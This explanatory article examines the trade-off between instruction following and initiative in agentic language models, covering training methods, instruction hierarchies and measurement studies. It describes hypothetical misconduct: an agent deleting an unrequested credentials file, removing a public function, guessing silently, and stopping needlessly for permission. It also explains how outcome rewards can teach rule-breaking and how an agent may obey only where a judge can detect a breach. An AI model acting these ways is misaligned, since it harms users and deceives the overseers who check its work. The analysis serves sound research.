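# Instruction following and initiative in agentic language models

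## What it means for an agent to follow instructions and to take initiative

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps. It reads files, runs commands or searches the web, uses the results to pick its next step, and repeats this until it ends its turn. Instruction following means doing what the agent is explicitly told, including how to do the work. These instructions come from the system prompt (the standing text that a company places before every conversation), the user and the applicable instruction files. Initiative means working toward the user's goal by choosing and taking steps that nobody spelled out. Several AI developers have reported that more of one can come with less of the other. People often call this "the trade-off", though they use the phrase for several different complaints.

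### From chat model to agent

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of writing and code. In this stage, called pre-training, the two coding models in Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) each went through more than 30 trillion tokens. A pre-trained model can continue a document plausibly, but it has not yet been trained to follow the instructions in it.

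Agentic tuning is further training that teaches the model to carry out multi-step tasks with tools. Companies do this differently. Poolside reports starting with "mid-training" on about 60 billion tokens, of which roughly 40% is reasoning, 30% is coding and agent work, and 30% is general chat, included partly to maintain instruction following. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example trajectories, which are full records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results on one task. More than three quarters of the tokens in this stage come from agentic work. To get the examples, Poolside turns real changes from public code repositories into tasks with hidden tests and has another model attempt them.

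In reinforcement learning the model stops copying and attempts the tasks itself, several times each, while a program scores the attempts. For a coding task that program is the repository's own test suite: 1 if the tests pass, 0 if they fail. A signal of this kind, which depends only on whether the final result passes a check, is an outcome reward. Poolside adds a few small penalties, for instance −0.1 for an attempt that quits before a minimum number of tool calls. Each attempt then competes with the others on the same task. If attempt *k* earned reward *R* and contains *n* tokens written by the model, its advantage *A* is

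$$A_k = R_k - \frac{\sum_{m \neq k} n_m R_m}{\sum_{m \neq k} n_m}$$

that is, its own reward minus the length-weighted average reward of the rest. Suppose four attempts of equal length, two of which pass. A passing attempt has an advantage of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and a failing one 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. Training makes the tokens of the first more likely and those of the second less likely. Apart from the small penalty on steps that cause tool errors, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless step in a successful attempt gains as much as the step that solved the problem.

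The last ingredient is the harness, the software around the model. The model only produces text; the harness supplies tools, instructions and permissions, runs the commands that the model writes, and feeds back the results. It can also require a person's approval for actions such as deletions, or block network access. An agent's behaviour therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a fault seen in one harness may not appear in another. Poolside runs its reinforcement learning in the same harness that it ships to customers, so the model is trained under the conditions in which it will be used.

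### Whose instructions count

Several parties write instructions to an agent, and they can contradict each other. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, the order of authority runs as follows:

1. Root rules, which nobody can override.
2. System rules, which only OpenAI can set.
3. Developer instructions, from whoever builds a product on the model.
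4. User instructions, from the person using that product.
5. Guidelines, defaults that context alone can override (a request to talk like a pirate lifts the default against swearing).

Instructions at a higher level override those at a lower level, and at the same level a later instruction overrides an earlier one. In this scheme, the developer is the company that wrote the agent's standing instructions, so a software developer who types a request into a finished coding agent is a user.

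Quoted passages, web pages and tool outputs rank below all five levels and have no authority of their own. In OpenAI's account, instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which hold a project's standing rules, can still have authority through implied delegation, even though an agent may read them with a tool like any other file. Somebody who asks a coding assistant to add a feature presumably wants it to respect the project's AGENTS and README files too. How much trust a text deserves depends on its source. An AGENTS.md in the working directory deserves more than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. Because an instruction file's authority is delegated, on this reading it should give way when the user explicitly says something else.

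*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) is the counterpart for Anthropic's Claude models. It gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to "operators" (which OpenAI calls developers), then to users, but adds that this is "not a strict hierarchy", since users keep some entitlements that no operator can remove. Claude should give operators the benefit of the doubt on odd-looking rules. If an airline's system prompt forbids talk of the weather, for example, Claude should assume a business reason, as a new employee would. Claude should treat instructions inside a tool result or a shared email as information to weigh, not as commands.

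Both documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully match the Spec, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. There is also some reason to doubt that formal rankings hold up well in practice. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models responded more to claims of authority or expertise than to formal priority markers. So an agent that breaks a rule may have ranked two instructions wrongly rather than shown too much initiative.

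### Why an agent needs both

A model that can do a task does not always follow instructions about how to do it. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026), researchers asked small Qwen models ordinary questions but told them to pick a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment, or return twice the correct answer. The models often ignored the instruction and answered normally, which a conventional accuracy score would have counted as success. These were small models on one-step questions, but *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) found a similar gap in agents given "skills", which are files of instructions for a kind of task. The agents frequently reached the goal in over 90% of cases, yet some models, including Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-Coder-Next, scored roughly 20 to 30 points below the strongest ones on instruction following. The researchers acknowledge that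 their tasks may have been too easy to separate the models by ability.

Obedience alone is not enough either, because no request lists every step. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 records of people working with agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful follow-up requirements from the project, but would have had to learn the rest from the user. When the researchers gave eight frontier models the partial instruction instead of the full specification, success rates fell by 53 to 67 points.

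Liu and colleagues conclude that an agent should treat an instruction as evidence of what the user wants, and should satisfy even requirements the user is not yet aware of. OpenAI is more restrictive. Its models should consider intent and context, but never pursue goals in ways that the instructions do not directly state or logically dictate. The disagreement matters most when the project makes a requirement likely but nobody has confirmed it. Liu and colleagues would have the agent act on that requirement, but it is doubtful whether OpenAI's wording allows this. Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally". In its example, if Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one it was asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them.

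### One request, five runs

Suppose a software developer working on a small website tells a coding agent, "Fix the failing login test; do not change the public interface." The public interface is the set of functions that other teams' programs call. The second half of the request is a constraint, an explicit limit on how the agent may do the task. The request also has a scope, the set of actions it authorizes, whether stated or reasonably implied. Reading the test, editing the login code and running the test again are within the scope, even though the developer mentioned none of them.

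In the first run, the agent finds that the login code treats "Ana@" and "ana@" as different addresses, corrects the comparison, reruns the test and reports what it did. This is the faithful fix, and the agent takes initiative at nearly every step to make it.

In the second, the agent moves the address handling into one place and also removes a public function. The login test passes, but the agent has broken a constraint because other teams' programs stop working.

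In the third, the agent makes the faithful fix, then finds an old credentials file that looks like a leftover and deletes it. No rule mentioned the file, but the request didn't authorize the deletion, even implicitly, and the file may be impossible to recover. This is an overeager action, meaning one that falls outside the scope of a harmless request and is taken while carrying it out. It would have been enough for the agent to mention the file in its final message.

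The fourth run uses a slightly different project, which has two failing login tests, one for the website and one for the mobile app. The request is therefore underspecified, meaning that it leaves open something that affects which action is right. The agent repairs the website test and never mentions the other. Its guess may be right, but it was wrong to guess without asking or telling the developer, who had no chance to correct it. Under OpenAI's guidance for unclear requests, a model may make a safe guess but should state it.

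In the fifth, the agent finds the faulty comparison but stops to ask whether it may edit that line, so the developer returns from lunch to a question instead of a fix. The stop is needless because the request already covered the edit, which is easy to undo.

| Run | Login test passes? | Stated rule kept? | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful fix | Yes | Yes | None |
| Public function removed | Yes | No | Broken constraint |
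| Credentials file deleted | Yes | Yes | Overeager action |
| Silent choice between two tests | One of two | Yes | Unasked assumption |
| Halt for permission | Not yet | Yes | Needless stop |

The two most common measurements each miss most of this. The pass rate, the share of tasks whose final result passes its check, is the same for the first three runs. The follow rate, the share of stated requirements that a trajectory satisfies, detects only the removed function in the table.

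A claim that agents trade instruction following for initiative could be about any of the four faults, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. The same remedy may not work for all of them either. An instruction in the harness to check with the user more often would probably have saved the credentials file and exposed the guess about the two tests, but it would also produce more needless stops. It might not have prevented the agent from removing the function if the agent had lost track of the rule by then and saw no reason to ask.

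### How the question arose

The first problem was to get models to follow instructions at all. OpenAI's GPT-3 could perform many tasks if the prompt contained a few examples, but it was trained to predict text rather than to do what a user wants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), researchers asked people to compare pairs of model outputs and used their preferences as the reward in reinforcement learning. The resulting models, InstructGPT, followed explicit constraints in the instruction more reliably than GPT-3. Initiative was hardly an issue, since a model that only writes a reply has little room to act beyond its instructions.

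By 2025 the models had tools, and their developers had begun to describe initiative as an adjustable trait. In May of that year Anthropic reported, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, that Claude Opus 4 seemed more willing than earlier models to take initiative in agentic work. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5 called the trait "agentic eagerness". Users could find it helpful in one place and annoying in another. In BLOG@CACM's *Claude 4's Agency in Practice*, Jenil Shah, a software engineering manager, described asking three Claude models to build the same plugin for a to-do application. He was pleased when Opus 4 added input validation and progress indicators he had not requested. Sonnet 4 added an unrequested fallback for failed calls to an outside service, which he did not want because he preferred an explicit error. This is one person's experience with one task, but neither addition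 broke a stated rule, so a follow rate could not have distinguished the additions he liked from the one he didn't.

The reported trade-off is that training or prompting that makes an agent better at finishing tasks alone may also make it worse at keeping to explicit limits, while efforts to rein it in may make it stop too often. Developers have each described a different part of this problem. Poolside reports that reinforcement learning without explicit supervision of instruction following tends to make a model forget the constraints in its system prompt. Anthropic's remark about Opus 4 concerned actions that nobody had requested. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* describes the opposite problem, which the makers of the code editor Cursor encountered when GPT-5 occasionally asked the user for clarification instead of carrying on as it should have. Only Poolside's account names a cause in the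 training itself.

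## How training for finished tasks can weaken instruction following

Training an agent to finish tasks could make it worse at following instructions in at least three ways. The reward may favour attempts that break a rule. New training may overwrite what the model learned earlier about following instructions. Training may also lengthen the model's reasoning so much that the instruction is thousands of tokens back by the time the model answers. Each has some evidence behind it, but much of that evidence comes from models trained on maths problems, and some claims about agents are developers' remarks without figures.

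### The reward argument

The argument about reward has four steps:

1. Agentic training rewards results.
2. Breaking a constraint sometimes makes a result more likely.
3. The reward does not register the breach.
4. Training therefore makes breaches more common.

Reinforcement learning for agents mostly rewards results. Poolside's only positive reward comes from passing the task's check. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar choice at Amazon, where a team turned a public base model with 106 billion parameters into an agent. In the coding stage, an attempt earned 1 if the final state passed the tests and 0 if it didn't, with no reward for individual steps. But this was one of several stages, and the team had already run another that rewarded instruction following directly. The argument therefore applies to one stage of training, and other stages may offset the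 pressure it describes.

Breaking a rule helps an agent finish some tasks but not others. The developer who wanted the login test fixed without changing the public interface ruled out some easy repairs, so an agent that ignores the rule has more ways to pass the test. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives examples from agents that make phone calls on someone's behalf: skipping a bank's authentication steps or calling outside business hours may settle a billing dispute sooner. But a rule about the wording of commit messages, the notes that accompany a code change, has no effect on the tests, so an outcome reward neither trains the agent to break the rule nor stops it from drifting away from it. A rule to read a file before editing it probably helps the agent pass. If so, the reward alone should train the agent to follow it.

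Outcome rewards miss many breaches. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) states the general principle that training penalizes a violation only when something detects it. The attempt fails if the project's own tests call the public function that the agent removed, but passes if only other teams' programs call it. None of the checks that Poolside lists compares an attempt with the system prompt.

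Even when all of this holds, the reward can reinforce breaking the rule only if the model breaks it in some of its training attempts and the attempts differ in their results. If four attempts all pass, each has an advantage of zero, even if two of them broke a rule. Li and Shi point out that training on the outcome alone then can't correct the breach. Both Poolside and the Amazon team remove agent tasks that the model reliably solves or never solves. On the remaining tasks, which the model solves only some of the time, a shortcut is more likely to determine whether an attempt passes.

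The argument also does not establish how broadly the effects of this training would generalize. An agent that earns reward by editing one forbidden file might learn to disregard constraints in general, or something much narrower about that kind of file.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an agent's attempts at a coding task pass 60% of the time when it obeys a rule and 70% of the time when it breaks the rule. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and all attempts have the same length. If the agent breaks the rule in half of its attempts, the average reward is 0.65. Attempts that break the rule then have an expected advantage of 0.70 − 0.65 = +0.05, and attempts that obey it have 0.60 − 0.65 = −0.05. Training therefore makes the agent slightly more likely to break the rule, even though nobody wanted that and attempts that obey the rule usually pass.

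How quickly this happens depends on how often the agent already breaks the rule. In the simplest case, a single adjustable number in the model sets the log-odds of a breach. The expected push on that number from each attempt is

$$(0.70 - 0.60)\,p(1-p)$$

where *p* is the current share of attempts that break the rule. At *p* = 0.5 the push is 0.025. At *p* = 0.01 it is about 0.001, roughly 25 times weaker. Earlier training that makes breaches rare therefore gives some protection, but the push still points the same way.

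Now add a judge that catches a breach with probability *q*, and pay the reward only if the attempt passes and the judge detects no breach. An obedient attempt still earns 0.60 on average, while a breach earns 0.70(1 − *q*). Obedience pays better when

$$0.70(1-q) < 0.60, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > 1 - \frac{0.60}{0.70} \approx 0.143$$

The judge only has to catch slightly more than one breach in seven. This is encouraging, but it depends on the rule costing the agent so little. The threshold rises if the judge also raises false alarms, and it rises much further if the rule blocks most of the easy solutions:

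| Case | Average reward for obeying | Chance of passing by breaking the rule | Share of breaches the judge must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule costs little | 0.60 | 0.70 | More than 14% |
| Same rule, but the judge wrongly rejects 10% of obedient attempts | 0.54 | 0.70 | More than 23% |
| Rule blocks most solutions | 0.10 | 0.70 | More than 86% |

A single catch rate also doesn't show which kinds of breach the judge misses. Suppose the judge reads the agent's final code but not the commands the agent ran. It then catches every breach in the code and none in the commands. Even if it catches half of all breaches, a breach by command still earns 0.70.

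A model that obeys instructions only where a violation would be detected loses no more reward in training than one that obeys everywhere, so the training records can't be used to tell them apart. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* builds on this problem and concludes that training makes the selectively obedient model more likely. In the paper's worked example, that conclusion follows only if the agent can tell which of its actions the judge sees. An agent that can't tell has to obey everywhere to avoid losing reward, and may keep obeying where nobody checks.

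### Training with and without a penalty

Li and Shi tested what happens when an agent's reward doesn't depend on how it reaches its result. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on TerminalBench, where an agent solves tasks by running commands in a real shell inside a container. They rewarded one version only for the outcome. For the other, they also subtracted reward whenever a fixed program detected a destructive command, such as one that deletes a whole directory or drops a database. Each figure below averages five training runs with different random seeds.

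| | Outcome only | Outcome and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
| Tasks solved | 12.2% ± 7.6 | 9.7% ± 6.0 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |

The penalty removed more than four fifths of the violations, and the agent didn't achieve this by doing less. This is good evidence that an outcome reward alone leaves harmful steps in place, but weaker evidence that it teaches them. Both columns describe trained agents, so the violations in the first may have been present before training. Breaking the rules also didn't clearly help the agent solve more tasks, since the difference in tasks solved is well within the noise. Finally, the penalty applied to destructive commands, which are closer to overeager actions than to violations of a user's written instructions.

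Both agents failed about nine tasks in ten, and Li and Shi acknowledge that a more capable model might behave differently. But they found the same pattern on simpler system administration and customer service tasks, where the agents mostly succeeded. The rules there included checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that someone had just refused. Agents trained only on the outcome broke such rules in nearly every episode, while the full method brought violations close to zero with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

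An independent replication would help. Li works at the agent company Pine AI, and a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8 did the planning, coding, experiments and writing while the authors directed it by voice.

### Forgetting earlier instruction training

A model can also become worse at following instructions without being rewarded for breaking them. Each new stage of training adjusts the same weights that earlier stages set. If the new tasks rarely require a behaviour, little in the training preserves it, and a change that helps with coding may damage it. Researchers call this loss of earlier behaviour catastrophic forgetting.

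Poolside uses this term for its models' loss of system-prompt constraints. It says that without explicit supervision of instruction following, over half of agentic tasks earn zero reward because the model violates the system message before anything evaluates its coding. This is hard to reconcile with the list of reward checks, none of which tests compliance with a system message. It also doesn't fit the reward argument very well, since training should discourage a violation that reduces the reward to zero. Every attempt at a task may have violated the system message. All would then have scored zero, and equal scores leave no advantage to learn from. Poolside gives no figures for instruction following before and after the reinforcement learning, so the evidence remains a developer's specific remark about its own models.

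*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Zhongguancun Academy and a partner institute, more directly compares two schedules for supervised fine-tuning. One trained the model on general data first and then on agentic data, and the other interleaved the two throughout. If forgetting is a problem, it should be worse with the sequential schedule, because nothing refreshes the general skills during the agentic stage. The interleaved schedule gave better results, and the team used it for the final model, with 96.5% general data and 3.5% agentic data.

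However, the report gives no scores for either schedule, and the advantage it describes is in agent performance, not specifically in instruction following. The team explains that agents need general skills, such as reasoning and precise constraint following, to work well. If so, neglecting instruction following would also hurt performance on the finished tasks, so even a developer who cared only about the pass rate would have a reason to protect instruction following.

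The Amazon recipe is the best evidence that later training doesn't inevitably make a model forget how to follow instructions. Chang and colleagues trained their model in eight consecutive stages and measured it after each. They acknowledge that teaching instruction following early does not protect it, because every later stage updates the same parameters. They tracked the model's score on IFEval, a test of 541 prompts with constraints a program can check, such as "no commas". The first agent stage below taught general tool use, and the second taught coding in a terminal. Neither stage rewarded instruction following.

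| After this stage | IFEval | Change in agent performance |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following training | 94.7% | |
| General agent training | 96.2% | Customer-service tasks (Tau2-Retail): 74.0% to 83.8% |
| Coding agent training | 95.7% | Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified): 65.6% to 67.8% |

So two rounds of outcome-only agent training left the score about a point higher. On IFBench, a harder test of the same kind, the model's score fell only slightly, from 77.8% after the instruction stage to 76.9% after all eight stages.

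These results suggest that rewarding agents for outcomes doesn't have to erase what they learned about following instructions, but they don't show that the agent followed its instructions while it was working. IFEval tests one reply to one prompt, and a model could score 96% on it yet forget a tool restriction after fifty commands. The coding stage was also brief, because the team ran out of compute before the model stopped improving. The two companies used different models, data and tests, so we can't tell from these results why Poolside saw forgetting and Amazon did not.

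### When long reasoning gets in the way

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and training on maths problems tends to reward this because it helps with difficult questions. Most research in this area studies such training, without tools or an environment to act in. It is relevant to agents because they also reason, and their trajectories put even more text between an instruction and the action it governs.

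Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, built a test called MathIF to measure the effect. It attaches one, two or three constraints to maths problems, from school exercises to competition questions, for a total of 420 prompts. A typical constraint is to answer in Chinese or to use no capital letters. If a prompt has *n* constraints and I(*C*ᵢ) is 1 when the answer satisfies constraint *i* and 0 otherwise, the two scores are

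$$\text{hard accuracy} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} I(C_i), \qquad \text{soft accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(C_i)$$

An answer that satisfies two of three constraints therefore has a hard accuracy of 0 and a soft accuracy of 0.67. The best of the 23 reasoning models tested had a hard accuracy of 51%. These models are now old, and the training experiments matter more here than the scores.

Fu and colleagues took four small Qwen models and trained each in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning used 18,000 worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model, keeping only those with the correct answer. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers. For Qwen2.5-7B the results were:

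| Training | Hard accuracy | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only, with a small reward for format | 14.5% | 24.8% |

In this controlled comparison, maths accuracy more than doubled while hard accuracy halved. Nearly all of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward. Adding reinforcement learning afterwards lowered hard accuracy by only another 0.2 points and raised maths accuracy by almost ten. The reward argument therefore can't explain most of the loss, although choosing the fine-tuning examples by their answers alone could have had a similar effect.

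The losses for the other three models were much smaller. Reinforcement learning alone lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 10.0% to 9.5%, a difference of two prompts out of 420. None of the four models satisfied all the constraints on more than 16% of the prompts at the start, so the experiment provides little evidence about models with thorough instruction training.

To test whether the length of the reasoning was responsible, Fu and colleagues continued reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different limits on the length of its answers. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, hard accuracy rose from 17.1% to 19.1%, but maths accuracy fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With 8,000 tokens, hard accuracy fell to 14.3% and maths accuracy rose to 39.8%. They also made the same model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" where it would have stopped. Soft accuracy declined steadily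 as they did this more often.

Fu and colleagues attribute this to longer chains of thought, which put more distance between the instruction and the answer and so dilute the model's attention to the instruction. Consistent with this, repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised the hard accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 43.8% to 59.3%. However, its maths accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. A 7-billion-parameter model's maths accuracy fell from 51.9% to 30.0%, with barely any gain in soft accuracy. Fu and colleagues call the loss modest, which is hard to accept for the smaller model.

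They also observe that models rarely solve a problem and satisfy its constraints at once, and take this as a sign that models sacrifice one goal for the other, but the same pattern would appear if the two abilities were unrelated. One of the models in that analysis solved 32% of the problems and satisfied all the constraints on 17% of the prompts. By chance, it would do both on about 5%, only solve the problem on 26%, and only satisfy the constraints on 12%. Most models also solved fewer problems once constraints were present, which is better evidence of a trade-off. Accuracy for Qwen3-14B, for example, fell from 71% to 64%.

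A later study, *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), suggests that reasoning changes which instructions a model follows more than how many. It tested models whose reasoning can be turned on or off. The weights and prompts stay the same, so the study compares ways of running a model, not ways of training it. On IFEval, reasoning lowered the scores of five Qwen3 models by 0.6 to 3.5 points, but the result changed on 10% to 20% of prompts, from pass to fail or the reverse. For the 14-billion-parameter model, 4.8% of prompts improved and 5.4% got worse, so the changes nearly cancelled out. For four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family, results changed on 19% to 24% of prompts, while overall scores stayed level or rose.

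Some of these changes may be ordinary instability, because the result on a borderline prompt can flip after almost any disturbance, but the changes also followed a pattern. Reasoning helped by an average of 5.3 points on constraints that require planning across the whole answer, such as counting or coordinating its parts. It hurt by 8.5 points on constraints that one stray word or comma can break. Senthil Kumar defined these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which would normally be a reason for doubt, but he then applied them unchanged to the Hunyuan models and found the same split in all four. Longer answers explain part of the loss, since they offer more chances for a slip. Among answers of similar length, the 8.5-point loss shrank to around 2 points.

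The study also casts some doubt on the idea that the model simply overlooks the instruction. Senthil Kumar used a separate model to score how closely each chain of thought related to the constraint. For planning constraints, this score hardly predicted whether the answer would comply. It was highest on average in cases where the model complied without reasoning but failed with it, so in those cases the model had apparently written about the constraint before breaking it. The score comes from a model built for web search, so it is only a rough guide to what the reasoning contains.

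Evidence from larger training runs is mixed as well. The *ZGCM-1* team found that too large a share of long reasoning examples weakened instruction following, and adjusted the proportions until it recovered, but reports no scores for this either. In another comparison, a checkpoint retrained on a mixture of reasoning examples and direct answers improved on IFEval from 72.6% to 78.0% when it answered without reasoning, though the team warns that the two checkpoints may have differed in other ways too. Chang and colleagues found that instruction training worked better after reasoning training than before it, particularly on complex instructions, and suggest that a model has to think about several constraints to satisfy them together. Reasoning training therefore doesn't seem to harm instruction following in every case, and the effect depends on both the proportion of long examples and what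 the model learns afterwards.

### Putting instructions back into training

The most direct remedy is to include constraints in the agentic tasks. Poolside does this before reinforcement learning begins. For each coding task, a generator writes several sets of suitable behavioural requirements and puts them in the system message. A stronger model then produces trajectories that solve the task and respect the requirements, and the new model learns from these. A judge splits each system message into separate requirements and scores the trajectory on every one. Poolside checked this judge against human annotations and built a version of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, that measures both the pass rate and the follow rate.

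The team varied the number of requirements, the teacher model and the strictness of filtering. It reports that these experiments improved instruction following and also raised the pass rate, but without published numbers the size of either gain is unknown. This would be a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that improves one measured quality without making any other worse. A strict trade-off would predict fewer finished tasks as instruction following improved, and the team reports no such drop.

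Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, do give numbers, though for reasoning models and not for agents. They started with simple instructions and added up to five constraints one at a time. A program can check a constraint such as "use JSON format", but not one such as imitating an author's style. For these they trained a small judge without human labels. If the model wrote one answer with the style constraint in the prompt and another without it, they assumed that the first satisfied the constraint and the second did not. The reward for an answer to an instruction with *k* constraints is the average of the scores *r*ᵢ for each one:

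$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

The training also included maths and science problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It raised a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from 61.7% to 71.7% on IFEval, while the model's average on six general benchmarks stayed at 52.0%. Among those benchmarks, competition maths fell from 51.2% to 49.9% on one year's problems and from 38.7% to 36.0% on another's, while logic and science improved. The training may therefore still weaken maths slightly, but by much less than it improves instruction following. Adding the constraints gradually also helped, as the model reached only 67.7% on IFEval without that step.

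Chang and colleagues used a stricter reward, given only when an answer satisfied every requirement. In part of their data, another model played a user who tried to make the assistant fail, for instance by revising earlier requirements or challenging the system prompt. This stage raised the IFEval score from 90.5% to 94.5% and the score on a test of remembering instructions across several turns from 31.1% to 55.8%. Scores rose by 3.2 points on a test of scientific knowledge and fell by 1.2 points on competition maths, a drop the team did not consider a real loss.

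Rewarding a model for following instructions can also go wrong. *LIFT* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward that checked only the constraints and ignored whether the response answered the prompt. The median length of its answers fell from 114 words to 18. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history in which no word appears more than four times, a rule that a very short reply easily satisfies. Such a reward misses failures to do the task, just as a reward based only on results misses broken rules. When Chang and colleagues also rewarded optional qualities, with around ten criteria per prompt, their model began to write long, repetitive answers that tried to cover as many criteria as possible.

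An agent trained only with penalties for violations can learn to stop acting, since doing nothing breaks no rules. When Li and Shi trained agents this way, with no reward for the outcome, the agents solved no tasks in any run. An agent trained with both signals can also learn to stop acting if every attempt at a task fails, because for a while it learns only from the penalties. Li and Shi therefore penalize specific bad actions and never a lack of progress, which an agent could avoid most easily by taking no steps. They also give a small credit for compliant actions, such as carrying out a required check, and begin with a few demonstrations so that the agent has some compliant behaviour to build on. Removing these additions made the results less reliable.

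Most of these methods add the two goals together or require both for a reward. *HIPO* (2026) sets a minimum instead. One judge scores how well a response obeys the system prompt and ignores the user's request, while another scores how well it serves the user and ignores the system prompt. Training then maximizes the average user score *J*₍user₎ as long as the average compliance score *J*₍sys₎ stays above a threshold τ:

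$$\max_\theta J_{\text{user}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{sys}}(\theta) > \tau$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. A simple sum would let a very helpful response make up for a broken rule, and the threshold limits how far this can go. But it applies to the average over many responses, so the model may still break a rule now and then, and it would gain the most by doing so where the rule gets in the way of what the user wants.

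## Whether agents obey stated rules while they work

The training experiments show how an agent could come to neglect its instructions, but not how often this happens in practice. Several studies from 2026 measured this, mostly for coding agents, and the results vary widely. An agent may follow one rule every time and never follow another, and a model that finishes nearly every task may still ignore many instructions about how to do the work. Some of the variation comes from the measurements, because a rule that leaves a trace in the finished code is much easier to check than a rule about how to work.

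### How to check whether an agent kept a rule

The simplest way to check the rule against changing the public interface is with a program that lists the public functions before and after the work and reports any that have disappeared. The login test still passes if a function that only other teams use is gone.

A program checks a rule the same way every time, but somebody first has to turn the rule into a condition on files, and many rules don't allow this. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected instruction files from 268 code repositories and used a language model to extract the instructions. Of the 8,726 that were explicit and concrete, about a quarter concerned behaviour that leaves no evidence in the files. One example is "run the linter", since a file with no style errors or likely mistakes for the linter to find looks the same whether or not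 the agent ran it.

Researchers usually have a second language model, called a judge, check rules that need interpretation. The judge scores each requirement separately, as Poolside's did. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* uses a judge to score how well agents follow skills. One skill tells agents to replace an outdated program, huggingface-cli, with its successor, hf, and the agent must repair a script that still uses the old program. The judge scores two lists of requirements, each worth 100 points, that the agent doesn't see. One covers the result, such as downloading the right model to the right folder. The other covers the skill's instructions, such as never mentioning the old program and checking the user's identity with one exact command.

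Other rules concern the order of the work. If the developer had added "run the tests before you edit anything", the finished code could look the same whether or not the agent complied, and only the trajectory would show the difference. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) automatically scores trajectories against a four-step plan for repairing software: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, patch the code, and validate the patch. A program labels each action with its step. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the program's.

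Let Φ be the set of planned steps, *m* their number, *S* the set of steps that appear in the trajectory, and *L* the largest number of planned steps whose first appearances come in the right order. The compliance score *PC* is then

$$PC = \left( \frac{|\Phi \cap S|}{|\Phi|} \cdot \frac{L}{m} \cdot \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup S|} \right)^{1/3}$$

The three fractions measure whether the agent took all the planned steps, whether it took them in order, and whether it stayed within the plan. An agent that finds the faulty code, patches it and stops has taken two of four steps, in order, with nothing extra. Its score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63, which seems high for an agent that skipped half the plan. An agent that takes all four steps but also runs the project's existing tests scores about 0.93, losing points for an addition most developers would welcome.

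All these methods need a stated rule to check against, so none of them would catch the deleted credentials file.

### Reaching the goal without following the skill

The skills study applied its two lists to about 1,000 tasks, drawn from some 500 public skills, and tested 19 models. Each model attempted every task with and without the corresponding skill. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the models.

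| Model | Goal completion, with skill | Instruction following, without skill | Instruction following, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.5 | 59.8 | 88.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 97.2 | 51.2 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5 | 56.5 | 79.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.0 | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 84.3 | 36.3 | 57.3 |

Even without seeing the skill, the agents followed a third to over half of its instructions (middle column), presumably because they would have done the job that way anyway. That part of the score does not reflect obedience. Having the skill raised Kimi K2.6's score by only 11.4 points, to 60.1. That was 22% of the 51.3 points it could have gained, while Opus 4.8 gained 70% of the points available to it. The two models differ even more by this measure than by their final scores.

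The study has some weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every attempt, including its own and those of other Anthropic models, and Anthropic models took the top three places for instruction following. The researchers say its scores generally matched their spot checks but acknowledge that it may be biased. They work at Tessl, the company whose registry supplied the skills. They told each agent which skills were relevant, so the scores leave out cases in which an agent never opens the right file.

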